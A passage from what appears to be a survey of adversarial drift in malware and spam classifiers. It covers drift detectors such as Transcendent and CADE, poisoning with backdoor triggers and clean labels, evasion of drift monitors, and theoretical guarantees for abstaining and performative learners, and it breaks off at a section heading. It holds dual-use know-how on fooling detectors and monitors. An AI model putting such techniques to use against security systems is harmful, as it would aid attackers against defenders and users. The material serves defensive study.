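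Transcendent, which Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, developed from an earlier system, ranks inputs with p-values. It first needs a measure of how strange an example is for a class, such as its distance from the class centre. Then

p-value of x for a class = number of training examples in the class at least as strange as x / number of training examples in the class

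If ten benign training apps have strangeness scores of 1 through 10 and a new app scores 9, two of the ten are at least as strange as the new app, so its p-value for the benign class is 0.2.

Transcendent derives credibility and confidence from the p-values. Credibility is the p-value for the predicted class, and confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class. In an example from Barbero and colleagues, an input has p-values of 0.32 and 0.08, so if the model predicts the first class, credibility is 0.32 and confidence is 0.92. Multiplying the two gives a single score of 0.29. A low score means strong drift.

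A file with p-values of 0.04 for benign and 0.01 for malware has a confidence of 0.99, because it fits the malware class even worse than the benign one. But its credibility is only 0.04, so the product of the two is also about 0.04 and the file goes to an analyst. Ranking files by model uncertainty could easily have missed it.

### What active learning gains under ordinary drift

Retraining on well-chosen labelled samples can prevent much of the decline in performance seen when a model is never updated. Chen and colleagues trained Android malware detectors on apps from 2012 and tested them on apps through 2018. A detector that was never updated missed 38 per cent of malware on average. With 200 newly labelled apps a month, the best earlier active learning method missed 14 per cent and had a false positive rate of 0.86 per cent. Their own method missed 9 per cent and had a false positive rate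 of 0.48 per cent. In one comparison, it matched earlier methods with an eighth of the labels.

Their network compresses each app, as an autoencoder does, but then classifies it instead of rebuilding it. Training keeps apps from the same malware family very close together, keeps different families fairly close, and pushes benign apps at least twice as far away. To rank a new app, the model predicts its label, pairs it with many training apps, and checks whether the distances fit that label. If the model labels an app malicious but the app lies close to benign ones, it gets a high score. In a case study, this ranking picked out apps from the family causing the most missed detections, while the older method did not.

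The gains may not hold over longer periods. Haque and colleagues report that the same method had an F1 of 92.4 per cent on the seven-year data but only 43 per cent on a twelve-year collection called LAMDA, and 30 per cent on twelve years of apps described by MaMaDroid's features. The collections differ in more than length, so time alone may not explain the lower scores. Haque and colleagues' own system, CITADEL, also learns from unlabelled apps. It reached 77.7 per cent on LAMDA but only 44.9 per cent with MaMaDroid's features.

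### Models that label their own data

Self-training avoids waiting for analysts to label new inputs. The model labels them itself, and the defender adds those it labels confidently to the training data. This can work well when the data change gradually. Alam and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points that slowly rotate around each other. The original classifier ends up mislabelling most points, but one that retrains on its own labels at each step can follow the rotation, because it still labels most points correctly each time.

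The model can also learn its own mistakes. Suppose 900 benign apps and 100 malicious ones arrive in a month. The model confidently labels 855 of the benign apps correctly. It confidently labels 40 of the malicious apps as malicious and 20 as benign. It is unsure about the rest. The defender adds the 915 confidently labelled apps to the training data. Only about 2 per cent of their labels are wrong, but the 20 mislabelled apps make up a third of the malware added, and they come from the blind spot. The next model will probably be even more confident that such apps are benign.

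DroidEvolver is the standard example of the danger of retraining a detector on its own labels. This Android malware detector combined several linear models and, after its initial training, learned only from labels that those models produced. Alam and colleagues recount that a later study tested it with a realistic share of malware and found a sudden, severe drop in performance, which the study attributed to self-poisoning from those labels. An improved version from the same study still decayed quickly when it had only its own labels to learn from.

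ADAPT tries to make self-training safer by setting a separate confidence cut-off for each class and adjusting it as the data change. Drift mostly affects malware, so a detector tends to be less confident about new malware than about new benign apps. A single cut-off would therefore admit many benign apps and little malware to the training set. ADAPT also trains on slightly altered copies of apps and on blends of two apps, which makes the model less overconfident. Alam and colleagues report that it beat other self-training methods on five data sets of Android, Windows and PDF malware.

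In the example above, a lower cut-off for malware would let retraining use more of the 40 doubtful malicious apps, though it might also include some mislabeled benign apps. It would not fix the 20 that the model confidently mislabels. The method also relies on drift being gradual, but an attacker who finds a new disguise can switch to it immediately.

### Fooling the classifier and the drift detector together

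Most tests of active learning use archived malware, whose writers could not respond to the way the defender chose inputs for review. In Herzog and colleagues' experiment, the attacker who added extra code to avoid labelling could respond, but the defender relied on the classifier's own uncertainty to choose inputs. Yang and colleagues gave the defender a separate drift detector. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware benign and the drift detector did not send it to an analyst.

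The classifier was a small neural network, and the drift detector was either CADE or Transcendent. Analysts usually examined the 500 most drifted files in a later month, a generous allowance equal to 8 per cent of the month's files in the Windows data and 12 per cent in the Android data. To escape review, an altered malicious file had to look less drifted than the file ranked 500th.

The attacker knew 10 per cent of the benign files and 10 per cent of the malware in the defender's original training set. The attacker trained surrogate models on these files and used the models to look for one set of changes that would work on all malware. The changes could only add to a file's features. In the Windows data, the attacker could alter 17 of 2,381 features. In the Android data, any feature could change from absent to present, but the attacker concentrated on the 200 or 1,000 that seemed most important.

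The attacker used the same changes in two attacks. The evasion attack applied them to malware. The poisoning attack first applied them to benign programs and got those programs, correctly labelled benign, into the defender's training data. The new model could then learn to treat the changes as a sign of a benign program. A pattern planted this way is called a backdoor trigger. The table shows how often the classifier alone labelled the altered malware benign when the surrogate was also a classifier.

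| Data and limit on changes | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, a quarter of each feature's range | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, each feature's full range | 100% | 100% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% |

When the changes were small, poisoning raised the success rate by 8 percentage points on the Windows data and 16 on the Android data, even though the defender trained on correct labels throughout. The results with large changes are weaker evidence of poisoning's effect, because evasion alone already worked almost every time and poisoning could add almost nothing.

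Larger changes generally made attacks more successful against the classifier alone, but could make them less successful against the classifier and CADE together. A file with extreme feature values may lie far on the benign side of the classifier's boundary and still be unlike any benign file in the training data. Changes designed with a surrogate classifier were affected most. Changes designed with a surrogate autoencoder, which brought malware closer to the benign centre, remained more effective.

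That advantage reversed when Transcendent used the same kind of autoencoder. Large changes designed with a surrogate classifier then worked better than those designed with an autoencoder, because Transcendent measured strangeness in this experiment by distance from a boundary between the classes. A file far on the benign side therefore looked typical of benign files, however odd it was otherwise. On the Windows data, Transcendent was much easier to fool when it used the classifier's internal representation instead of an autoencoder's. A drift detector that uses the classifier's internal representation probably makes many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

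Unexpectedly, adding more poisoned files sometimes made the combined attack less successful against detectors that used autoencoders. Yang and colleagues explain that an autoencoder has to keep files distinct to rebuild them, and there is little room near the benign centre. As poisoned files crowd that area, training moves files with the trigger outwards, where they look drifted.

Their measurements support this only in part. When the attacker and defender both used a small autoencoder on Windows data, the average distance of triggered malware from the benign centre doubled, from 1.15 to 2.33, as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. When the defender used a larger autoencoder, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. On Android data, the distance rose for both autoencoder sizes if the attacker had also used an autoencoder.

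These results suggest that a drift detector helps most when it represents the data differently from the classifier and the attacker doesn't know what kind of detector is in use. The attacker in this experiment couldn't test files against the whole system, but one who could might find out.

### Staying below the alarm

Some monitors look for changes in the whole stream instead of ranking individual files. Acharya and Zhang tested an attack on this kind of monitoring in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about a Windows malware classifier, and altered lists of features without building working programs. The attacker tried to get malware labelled benign while keeping the classifier's scores, as a group, close to what they had been.

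One measure of change they used is the population stability index, or PSI. It divides the scores into ranges and compares the share of inputs in each range before and after:

PSI = the sum over ranges of (share after − share before) × ln(share after / share before)

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI above 0.25 as a major shift. The table shows some of the results, with the size of each change given in standard deviations of the feature.

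| What the attacker also tried to keep small | Largest change per feature | Malware labelled benign | Average PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.005 | 3.1% | 0.10 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 72.0% | 0.51 |
| Distance between each file and its original | 0.2 | 3.5% | 0.09 |
| Difference between the altered and original malware as groups | 0.1 | 58.5% | 0.30 |
| Difference between the altered and original malware as groups | 0.2 | 94.9% | 0.33 |

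The attacks that caused little drift hardly worked. Their success rate of about 3 per cent includes any malware that the classifier would have missed without a disguise, so the true effect may be close to zero. But the trade-off between evasion and drift is not fixed. Acharya and Zhang found that keeping the groups similar caused more drift than leaving the attack unconstrained at the smallest changes they tried, but did better with larger changes. The attack in the last row evaded detection more often than the unconstrained attack in the second row and had a lower PSI.

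All of these figures compare malware with malware, which a defender can't do without already knowing which inputs are malware. The signal is much weaker across the whole stream. In the example at the start of this section, the share of inputs that the model flags falls from 1.09 to 0.50 per cent when the attackers move. With two ranges, flagged and unflagged, the PSI is about 0.005, which is far too low to raise an alarm. It would be about 3 for the attacks alone. Attackers who make up a small part of the stream may therefore not need to hide their drift.

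Another weakness is that many monitors only test whether a recent window of data differs from a reference window. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer proved in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* which changes such a comparison must miss, however good the test is. Suppose criminals send one scam every morning and another every afternoon, and the monitor compares the last 24 hours with the 24 hours before. Both windows always contain the same mix, so the monitor never detects the switch between scams.

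They confirmed this on artificial streams of 1,000 samples. When the data alternated in step with two sliding windows, the test detected no significant change, while a monitor with a growing reference window detected the drift easily. A defender can combine monitors with different windows, so that a change goes undetected only if all of them miss it. Methods that look for any change within a single window don't have this weakness.

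The result is of limited use to attackers. A pattern that repeats in every window can hide changes in timing, but a lasting move into the blind spot changes the average mix, and a sensitive enough comparison would eventually detect it. Hinder and colleagues mention a different gap that could hide a lasting change, which is that some tests examine only one feature at a time. If two features each occur in half of all inputs, always together before the change and never together afterwards, such a test finds nothing, because each feature still occurs in half of the inputs.

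### Poisoning with correct labels

Human labelling doesn't stop every kind of poisoning. Barreno and colleagues attacked the spam filter SpamBayes with correctly labelled spam that also contained many ordinary words. After retraining, the filter treated those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail. The attacker hopes the user will lose patience and switch the filter off.

Barreno and colleagues tested two versions. A dictionary attack uses as many words as possible and affects all mail. A focused attack uses words the attacker expects in one message, such as a competitor's bid. In both, the attacker's messages made up 1 per cent of a training set of about 1,000. The table shows how much legitimate mail the filter still labelled legitimate, first without a defence and then with one. For the focused attacks, the figures refer only to the targeted message.

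| Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| 90,000 common words from internet newsgroups | 47% | 95% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| Focused, half of the target's words guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all of the target's words guessed | 0% | 21% |

The defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each message before admitting it to the training data. It trains small filters with and without the message and compares their accuracy on messages with known labels. If the new message lowers accuracy by an unusually large amount, the defence discards it. This removed every dictionary message but at most a quarter of the focused ones. A focused message targets a single future email, so it may not affect how the filters classify the test emails.

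The defence increased training time about a hundredfold in an unoptimised version. More seriously, it may also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which are the examples a defender most needs under adversarial drift. Barreno and colleagues acknowledge this problem but couldn't measure it. Such examples can resemble legitimate mail more than they resemble old spam, so learning from them may at first cause errors on the old test messages.

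### Slow poisoning and false drift

An attacker can also change what a system treats as normal. Suppose a network monitor raises an alarm when traffic exceeds last week's average by more than 20 per cent. An attacker who suddenly doubles the traffic sets off the alarm, but one who increases it by 15 per cent a week can double it in five weeks undetected, because each week's traffic becomes the next week's baseline. Kuppa and Le-Khac describe a similar threat to industrial control systems, in which an intruder changes sensor readings so slowly that both the intrusion detector and the drift detector accept them.

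Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied this kind of attack in *ANTIDOTE* (2009). The detector they attacked learned the main patterns of variation in traffic across a large network and flagged traffic that did not fit them. The attacker sent junk traffic along the route of a planned attack, so that the retrained detector treated large swings there as normal. Moderate amounts of junk greatly improved the attacker's chances of avoiding detection later, and spreading the poisoning over several retrainings made it harder to notice. The paper's defence was to learn the patterns with a statistical method that gives extreme values less influence, which removed much of the attacker's advantage.

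Attackers can also exploit a system that retrains whenever it detects drift. Many such systems start saving recent data when they detect the first signs of a change. If the change grows, they replace the classifier with one trained on the saved data. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that an attacker who fakes a change can choose much of the new classifier's training data. Even if analysts recognise the fake inputs, they lose time reviewing them. If analysts can review only the 500 strangest files, an attacker whose malware ranks 300th could push it off the list by sending a few hundred harmless but stranger files.

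They tested five existing drift detectors on twelve streams of data, some artificial and some real, including network attacks. In one experiment, they gave random wrong labels to 5 to 25 per cent of the examples. At the higher rates, the classifiers using these detectors often did little better than guessing. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 batches of artificial data, each with 250 consistent examples. At worst, this left the classifiers less accurate than random guessing. The consistent false data therefore did more damage than the random errors, although even 100 batches made up at most 2.5 per cent of any stream.

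The paper's own detector is a neural network that learns to rebuild recent data and signals drift when the trend in its errors changes. It limits the influence of extreme examples and can ignore features that seem corrupted. Classifiers that used the detector stayed much more accurate in both experiments. Limiting the influence of extreme examples helped more against scattered wrong labels, while ignoring features that seemed corrupted helped more against consistent batches.

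Korycki and Krawczyk injected false data that wasn't designed to fool the detector under test, so their results don't show how it would cope with an attacker who targeted it. The detector also depends on hostile data being a small part of the stream. In malware detection, a genuine new family may also first appear as a small, consistent group of unfamiliar files. A detector that ignores such groups to avoid poisoning could delay retraining on the new family until that family had become common.

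## What can be guaranteed when an adversary picks the inputs?

An experiment shows how well a defence holds up only against the attacks tested, whereas a theorem can bound the errors that any attacker could cause, if its assumptions hold. Most such theorems come from online learning, which treats prediction as a game played in rounds. In each round, the adversary picks an instance, and the learner predicts its label, sees the true label and updates its model. In drift terms, the adversary chooses X_t after studying H_t.

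### Mistakes on a line

Suppose a file has one feature, a score between 0 and 1, and is malicious if the score is at or above an unknown threshold. After some labelled examples, the threshold must lie in the gap between the highest benign score and the lowest malicious one. The learner can therefore classify every score outside that gap correctly and risks mistakes only on scores inside it.

If scores arrive at random from a fixed distribution, mistakes soon become rare. After n examples, the next score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. It can fall in the gap only if it is one of the two scores nearest the threshold, one on each side, so the chance is at most 2/(n + 1). Over 10,000 rounds, that adds up to fewer than 19 expected mistakes.

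Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* that an adversary can pick a score in the gap every time. Suppose the first score is 0.5 and the learner predicts benign. The true label is then malicious, so the threshold is at or below 0.5, and the adversary next sends 0.25. The learner is wrong in every round, and the gap never closes because there is always another number inside it. The adversary must know the learner's method to work out in advance a threshold that makes every prediction wrong, but a learner that guesses at random would still be wrong about half the time.

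The number of mistakes is limited if there are only 1,024 possible thresholds. The halving algorithm keeps every threshold that fits the labels so far and predicts the label that most of them give the next input. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining thresholds were wrong too, and the algorithm discards them. Since 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, it makes at most 10 mistakes, however many inputs arrive. The adversary can force all 10 by always picking an input that splits the remaining thresholds in half.

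Two measures of a class of rules explain the difference. The first, the VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), governs how many mistakes a learner makes on random inputs. It is the size of the largest set of instances that the class shatters, meaning that for every way of labelling the set, some rule in the class produces those labels. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 because they can give a single score either label, but they can't label a low score malicious and a higher one benign.

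The Littlestone dimension determines the worst case. It is defined using trees in which each node is an instance and the true label decides which instance comes next. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every sequence of labels along a path from root to leaf fits some rule in the class. It is 10 for the 1,024 thresholds and infinite for thresholds on a continuous line, while the VC dimension is 1 in both cases.

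Real classifiers store numbers with limited precision, so their Littlestone dimension is finite. A linear filter with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^16,000 settings, so the halving algorithm would make at most 16,000 mistakes. But no computer could track the votes of that many filters. The bound also holds only if one of those settings classifies every input correctly, which is impossible if a harmful app and a harmless one have identical features.

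Late labels do more damage. Suppose that attackers send 1,000 files a day and labels take a week. Attackers can then repeat each of the 10 mistakes on the line about 7,000 times before the learner receives the correct label, for a total of about 70,000 missed attacks. If nobody ever notices the first mistake, attackers can keep exploiting it without having to find another.

A defender who cares mainly about missed attacks could flag every score above the highest one confirmed as benign. No attack would get through, and after n benign examples, the next ordinary benign file would cause a false alarm with probability at most 1/(n + 1). This works well when each file is reduced to a single score. With thousands of features, almost every new benign file differs in some way from all the confirmed ones, so the defender would flag nearly everything.

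### Adversaries who cannot aim precisely

The adversary on the line has to hit a gap that is less than a millionth wide after 20 rounds. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, examine what happens if the adversary can't aim that well. In each round, the adversary chooses a distribution D_t, and chance draws the instance from it. The distribution must be σ-smooth, which means that for every set of instances A,

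D_t(A) ≤ U(A) / σ

where U is the uniform distribution and σ lies between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.01, the adversary can make any set at most 100 times as likely as it would be under uniform sampling. A gap 0.001 wide then receives at most 10 per cent of the inputs.

The bound concerns regret, the learner's mistakes minus those of the best single rule in hindsight, so it doesn't require any rule to be perfect. Let T be the number of rounds and d the VC dimension. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, expected regret is at most

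√(T × d × ln(T/(dσ))) + d × ln(T/(dσ))

Haghtalab and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. The bound does not depend on the Littlestone dimension, even though the adversary may choose each distribution after seeing all the earlier rounds. In their proof, they generate the adversary's inputs together with a larger collection of purely random ones, roughly 1/σ per round, so that the collection almost certainly contains every input the adversary sends. The adversary can therefore place only a few inputs in a small region if few of the random inputs fall there.

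For a million rounds, d = 10 and σ = 0.001, the formula gives about 13,800, or 1.4 per cent of rounds. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the million rounds contain only 1,000 attacks, and the learner could miss them all without exceeding the bound.

Smoothness is plausible when chance affects what the classifier measures, as with the timing of network packets. It doesn't describe a spammer, who controls the text exactly and can send one message a million times. If messages consist of 1,000 yes-or-no features, this spammer is σ-smooth only for σ = 2 to the power of −1,000. The bound still holds because σ appears inside a logarithm. For a linear filter, however, it exceeds the number of rounds until the defender has labelled about 1.8 million messages.

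The uniform distribution is also a strange reference point for email, since nearly all random combinations of words are gibberish. Later work allows any fixed reference distribution. According to *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025), most of it assumes that the learner knows this distribution, though recent results remove the requirement. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for an unknown reference distribution, with regret that is optimal except for an extra factor of √d. This helps a defender, who can't specify the distribution of next year's traffic. But a single reference distribution still has to cover every round, and an attack that uses inputs with zero probability under that distribution violates the assumption for every σ.

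### Permission to abstain

An adversary who finds one misclassified input can send it repeatedly, so a classifier that must label everything can't have a low error rate on arbitrary inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the classifier abstain, for instance by passing an input to a human. The classifier trains on n labelled examples from the usual distribution of inputs. It then receives a batch of n unlabelled inputs, any number of which an adversary may have replaced after studying the classifier.

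Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for a rival rule that agrees with the classifier on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. It abstains wherever the two disagree, then looks for another rival, and stops when none disagrees on enough of the remaining inputs. In the example of the line, suppose a third of the batch falls in the gap between known benign and known malicious scores. Some rival threshold will then disagree with the classifier on many of those inputs. The algorithm needs the whole batch because a single input in the gap would not stand out. In a test on handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues added many copies of the letters the classifier got wrong, as a spammer would resend messages that got past a filter. A simplified version of their method rejected mostly those copies and kept accuracy high.

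The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier mislabels at most a share e of the batch and abstains on at most a share e of the normal inputs, where

e = √((2d/n) × log₂(2n)) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

With d = 10 and n = 100,000, e is about 5.9 per cent. In a batch of 100,000 inputs with 1,000 attacks, that allows 5,900 errors, so the classifier could again miss every attack. To guarantee that it misses no more than 100 attacks, e would have to be 0.1 per cent, which takes about 600 million labelled examples. The defender can reduce errors by abstaining more often, but for some classes of rules no algorithm can make the shares of errors and abstentions both shrink faster than √(d/n).

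The limit on abstentions covers only normal inputs. If attackers replace a fifth of the batch, the classifier may abstain on that entire fifth, and on 5.9 per cent of the normal inputs as well. Analysts who can review about 80 files a day could not keep up with either group alone.

### Abstaining one input at a time

Many filters must decide on each input as it arrives, without waiting for a batch. Goel and colleagues study a stream in which ordinary inputs come from a fixed distribution and an adversary can inject any number of others. The injected inputs also receive their true labels, so the adversary can't mislabel them. The learner is penalized for every wrong prediction, but for abstaining only when the input was ordinary. It isn't told which inputs were injected.

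When inputs are scores on a line, the learner can abstain on every score in the gap. It then never makes a mistake, and over T rounds it abstains on at most 2 ln T ordinary inputs, or about 28 in a million rounds. Injections don't hurt the learner, because each labelled score in the gap makes the gap narrower. This approach also suits the way defenders work, because the learner needs labels only for the inputs on which it abstained, which are the ones analysts examine.

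A cautious learner abstains too often when the rule is slightly more complex. Suppose that files are malicious if their scores lie in either of two ranges, and that ordinary files almost never fall in the second. Until the learner finds the second range, it could lie between any two benign scores, so a cautious learner abstains on nearly everything. A better strategy is to guess benign when the nearest known scores on both sides are benign. Each wrong guess reveals one of the two ranges, so the learner makes at most two such mistakes.

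For general classes of rules, the learner therefore has to risk mistakes that teach it a lot. Let ρ_k be the probability that the rules not yet ruled out shatter k ordinary inputs drawn at random. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, combine these probabilities into one measure of remaining uncertainty. In a version that abstains on no more than two ordinary inputs on average, it is

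Θ = 1 + Tρ_1 + T²ρ_2 + … + T^d ρ_d

For each input, the learner works out what Θ would become under either label. If both values exceed three quarters of the current Θ, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave Θ larger, so a mistake always removes at least a quarter. Θ starts at no more than (1 + T)^d and can't fall below 1, which gives

mistakes ≤ d × ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3)

On the line, ρ_1 is the chance that an ordinary score falls in the gap. The learner keeps guessing until the expected number of ordinary scores in the gap over the whole run is below one. With a million rounds, it makes at most about 20 mistakes before reaching that point. From then on, abstaining in the gap rarely affects ordinary scores.

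The table compares the guarantees for d = 10 and a million rounds. In the last row, Blanchard and colleagues' learner isn't given the distribution of ordinary inputs, and the adversary must choose all injections in advance.

| Guarantee | Mistakes, at most | Ordinary inputs on which the learner abstains, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, known distribution | about 1,400 | 60 |
| Blanchard and colleagues, known distribution | about 480 | 2 |
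| Blanchard and colleagues, unknown distribution | about 21,500 | about 3,200 times a constant |

A defender rarely knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, and past traffic is an unreliable guide to it when some of that traffic came from attackers. Suppose the learner estimates ρ_1 as the fraction of past inputs whose labels it couldn't have inferred from the others. If there are 2 such inputs among 100, the estimate is 2 per cent. An attacker can lower it to 0.02 per cent by sending 9,900 copies of a file whose label the learner can already infer, even though the copies give it no new information. The method in the last row avoids this by adding up the unresolved sets of inputs without dividing by the size of the history.

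Progress on the unknown case has been quick. Goel and colleagues could handle only rules of VC dimension 1 and rectangular regions. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, covered every class with a finite VC dimension d, with errors that grow as the three-quarter power of T. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT). *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) had already proved that some classes of VC dimension 1 force errors of order √T, so there is little room for improvement. In the extended version of that proof, the adversary creates many identical-looking stretches of traffic, only one of which is ordinary. Predictions are risky in all of them, and the learner can't tell which is the one where abstaining will count against it.

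An adversary who fixes all injections in advance differs considerably from an attacker who responds to every new model. Blanchard and colleagues also have a result for adversaries who respond, but for linear classifiers with p features, its bounds include a term proportional to p⁵. With only 20 features, p⁵ is 3.2 million, which is more than the number of rounds in the example.

Blanchard and colleagues' motivating example is a computer processor that guesses which way a program will branch, starts work early, and finds out moments later whether it guessed right. Their guarantees still hold if the learner gets no label after abstaining, and so does Goel and colleagues' guarantee for known distributions. In malware detection, though, the missing labels are mostly for attacks that the classifier confidently called benign. All of these methods except the cautious learner rely on feedback about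 their wrong predictions.

They also assume that the revealed labels are correct. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, a 2025 thesis, allows some labels to be wrong at random, for thresholds on a line when the learner knows the distribution. Antivirus labels would fit even this assumption poorly, because most of their errors are missed malware. The thesis also corrects part of Goel and colleagues' argument for unknown distributions.

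### Retraining as a feedback loop

The guarantees so far assume almost no limits on the adversary. Another approach is to assume that the inputs respond to the deployed model in a regular way and ask where repeated retraining leads. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach in *Performative Prediction*, with examples such as a bank whose high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that adversarial attacks fit the same framework.

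Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that follows when the model is in use. Each retraining picks the parameters that would have done best on the data produced by the last model:

θ_t+1 = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ_t)

The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back.

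Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough. They call the response ε-sensitive if

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × the distance between θ and θ′

where W is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability around. The condition for convergence is

ε < γ/β

Here γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten retrainings cut the distance by a factor of at least a thousand.

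Loan applicants might meet the condition by adjusting their finances a little when the bank adjusts its model a little. But an attacker who makes the easiest change that gets past the filter can switch to a very different attack after a small change to the filter. An example from Perdomo and colleagues can be adapted to spam. Suppose that a spammer has two wordings, A and B, and that the filter gives A a suspicion of θ and B a suspicion of 1 − θ. The spammer always sends the less suspicious one, choosing B in a tie. Retraining with a squared loss sets θ to the share of the latest spam that used A. If θ is 0, all the spam uses A, so retraining sets θ to 1. All the spam then uses B, and retraining sets θ back to 0. This cycle repeats indefinitely, and each retrained filter gives zero suspicion to the spam that arrives next.

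With this loss, γ and β are equal, so convergence requires ε to be below 1. But moving θ from 0.499 to 0.5 switches all the spam from A to B. A change of 0.001 in the model moves the data by a distance of 1, so ε would have to be at least 1,000. Smaller changes around the same point require an even larger ε, so no finite value is large enough. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can also fail to converge when the response is smooth but too strong.

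Randomising among models removes the need for any such condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that if a learning algorithm's average regret shrinks towards zero, a random choice among the models it has produced is approximately stable, however abruptly the data respond. This means that no single model would have done much better on the data that the random choice produced. In the spam example, an algorithm that takes small steps ends up moving between values of θ such as 0.49 and 0.51. Its average loss is about 0.26, compared with 1 for full retraining, and no fixed θ could get below 0.25 on the same data.

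This stability does little to protect people from spam. If the filter blocks a wording only when its suspicion of that wording is above 0.5, the spammer always sends the other wording, and every message arrives. A stable model is the best fit to the data that result from deploying it, but those data may consist entirely of attacks it can't stop.

Training on more history can also stop the alternation. If the filter sets θ to the share of all past spam that used A, θ runs 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, approaching 0.5. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier models as well as the latest one converges for a wider range of problems, and reports experiments in which it converged faster.

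Each step in the loop requires deploying a model and waiting for the response. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number of deployments needed for a nearly stable mixture to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, that is about 50 deployments for ten parameters and a precision of 0.01, and about 7,000 for 1,000 parameters and a precision of 0.001. At one deployment a day, 7,000 would take about 19 years. A nearly matching lower bound rules out a large improvement in the worst case.

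The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. Attackers learn, so a filter that worked in January may receive different spam if the defender brings it back in June. Farina and Perdomo's first paper extends its result to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, a setting closer to an arms race.

### Reacting or planning ahead

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) disputes the view, common among security experts, that defenders should find weaknesses before attackers do and that reacting to attacks is a losing strategy. It models a system as a network of steps an attacker can take, such as breaking into a web server and from there into a database. The defender divides a fixed budget B among the steps. The cost of attacking a step is proportional to the money spent defending it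 and inversely proportional to the size of its attack surface, w.

The reactive defender starts out knowing nothing about the system. After each attack, it moves some of its budget towards the steps that the attacker used. The planning defender knows every step and every reward from the start but has to choose one allocation and keep it. Even so, reacting costs little in the long run. If there are E steps, then after T attacks the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds the profit against the best fixed plan by at most

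B × √(ln E / (2T)) + B × (ln E + the average of 1/w) / T

For 100 steps with w = 1, that is about 21 per cent of the budget after 100 attacks and 5 per cent after 1,000. The attacker may know the defender's allocation before each attack and need not behave rationally.

Reacting can even be better than planning with imperfect knowledge. Suppose only one of ten equally exposed servers holds data worth stealing, and the defender doesn't know which. A defender who plans ahead has to spread the budget evenly, so the valuable server gets a tenth of it. A reactive defender learns from the attacks which server matters.

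The result depends on several conditions that retraining often violates. The defender has to see each attack and the route it took. A step that no attacker has been seen using gets no budget, so a password thief whom nobody notices could use the same route for years. No single attack can be catastrophic, because a reactive defender has to survive an attack to learn from it. The defender must also be able to move resources freely, and the attacker's costs must rise steadily as the defender spends more. Barth and colleagues deliberately leave out the patching of individual flaws, where extra work has no effect until the flaw is closed. Closing a classifier's blind spot is often more like patching than like the gradual case they analyze.

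The comparison with a fixed plan also makes the reactive defender look better than it should when attackers keep moving, because any single plan may do badly against them. Barth and colleagues can extend the result to planners who revise their allocation a fixed number of times, but not to one who anticipates every move. They advise defenders to consider all past attacks, giving older ones exponentially less weight, rather than overreact to the latest one, as the filter that alternated between 0 and 1 did.

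*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) relaxes some of these conditions. It studies games in which the defender commits to a strategy and attackers respond to it. The number of attackers, their types and the intensity of their attacks can change arbitrarily from round to round. The defender's regret still grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, even though a small change in the defence can make attackers switch targets abruptly. When the defender receives only aggregate information about the attacks, regret grows as √T. An email provider might get similar information from the daily number of complaints, without labelling individual messages, though this count would miss victims who never notice an attack.

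## Which designs leave the adversary fewer places to go?

Attackers adapt to the classifier they face, so a defender can influence what they do next by changing the classifier's design. Some designs make one kind of disguise useless, while others make it harder for attackers to find out which disguises work.

### One classifier per family

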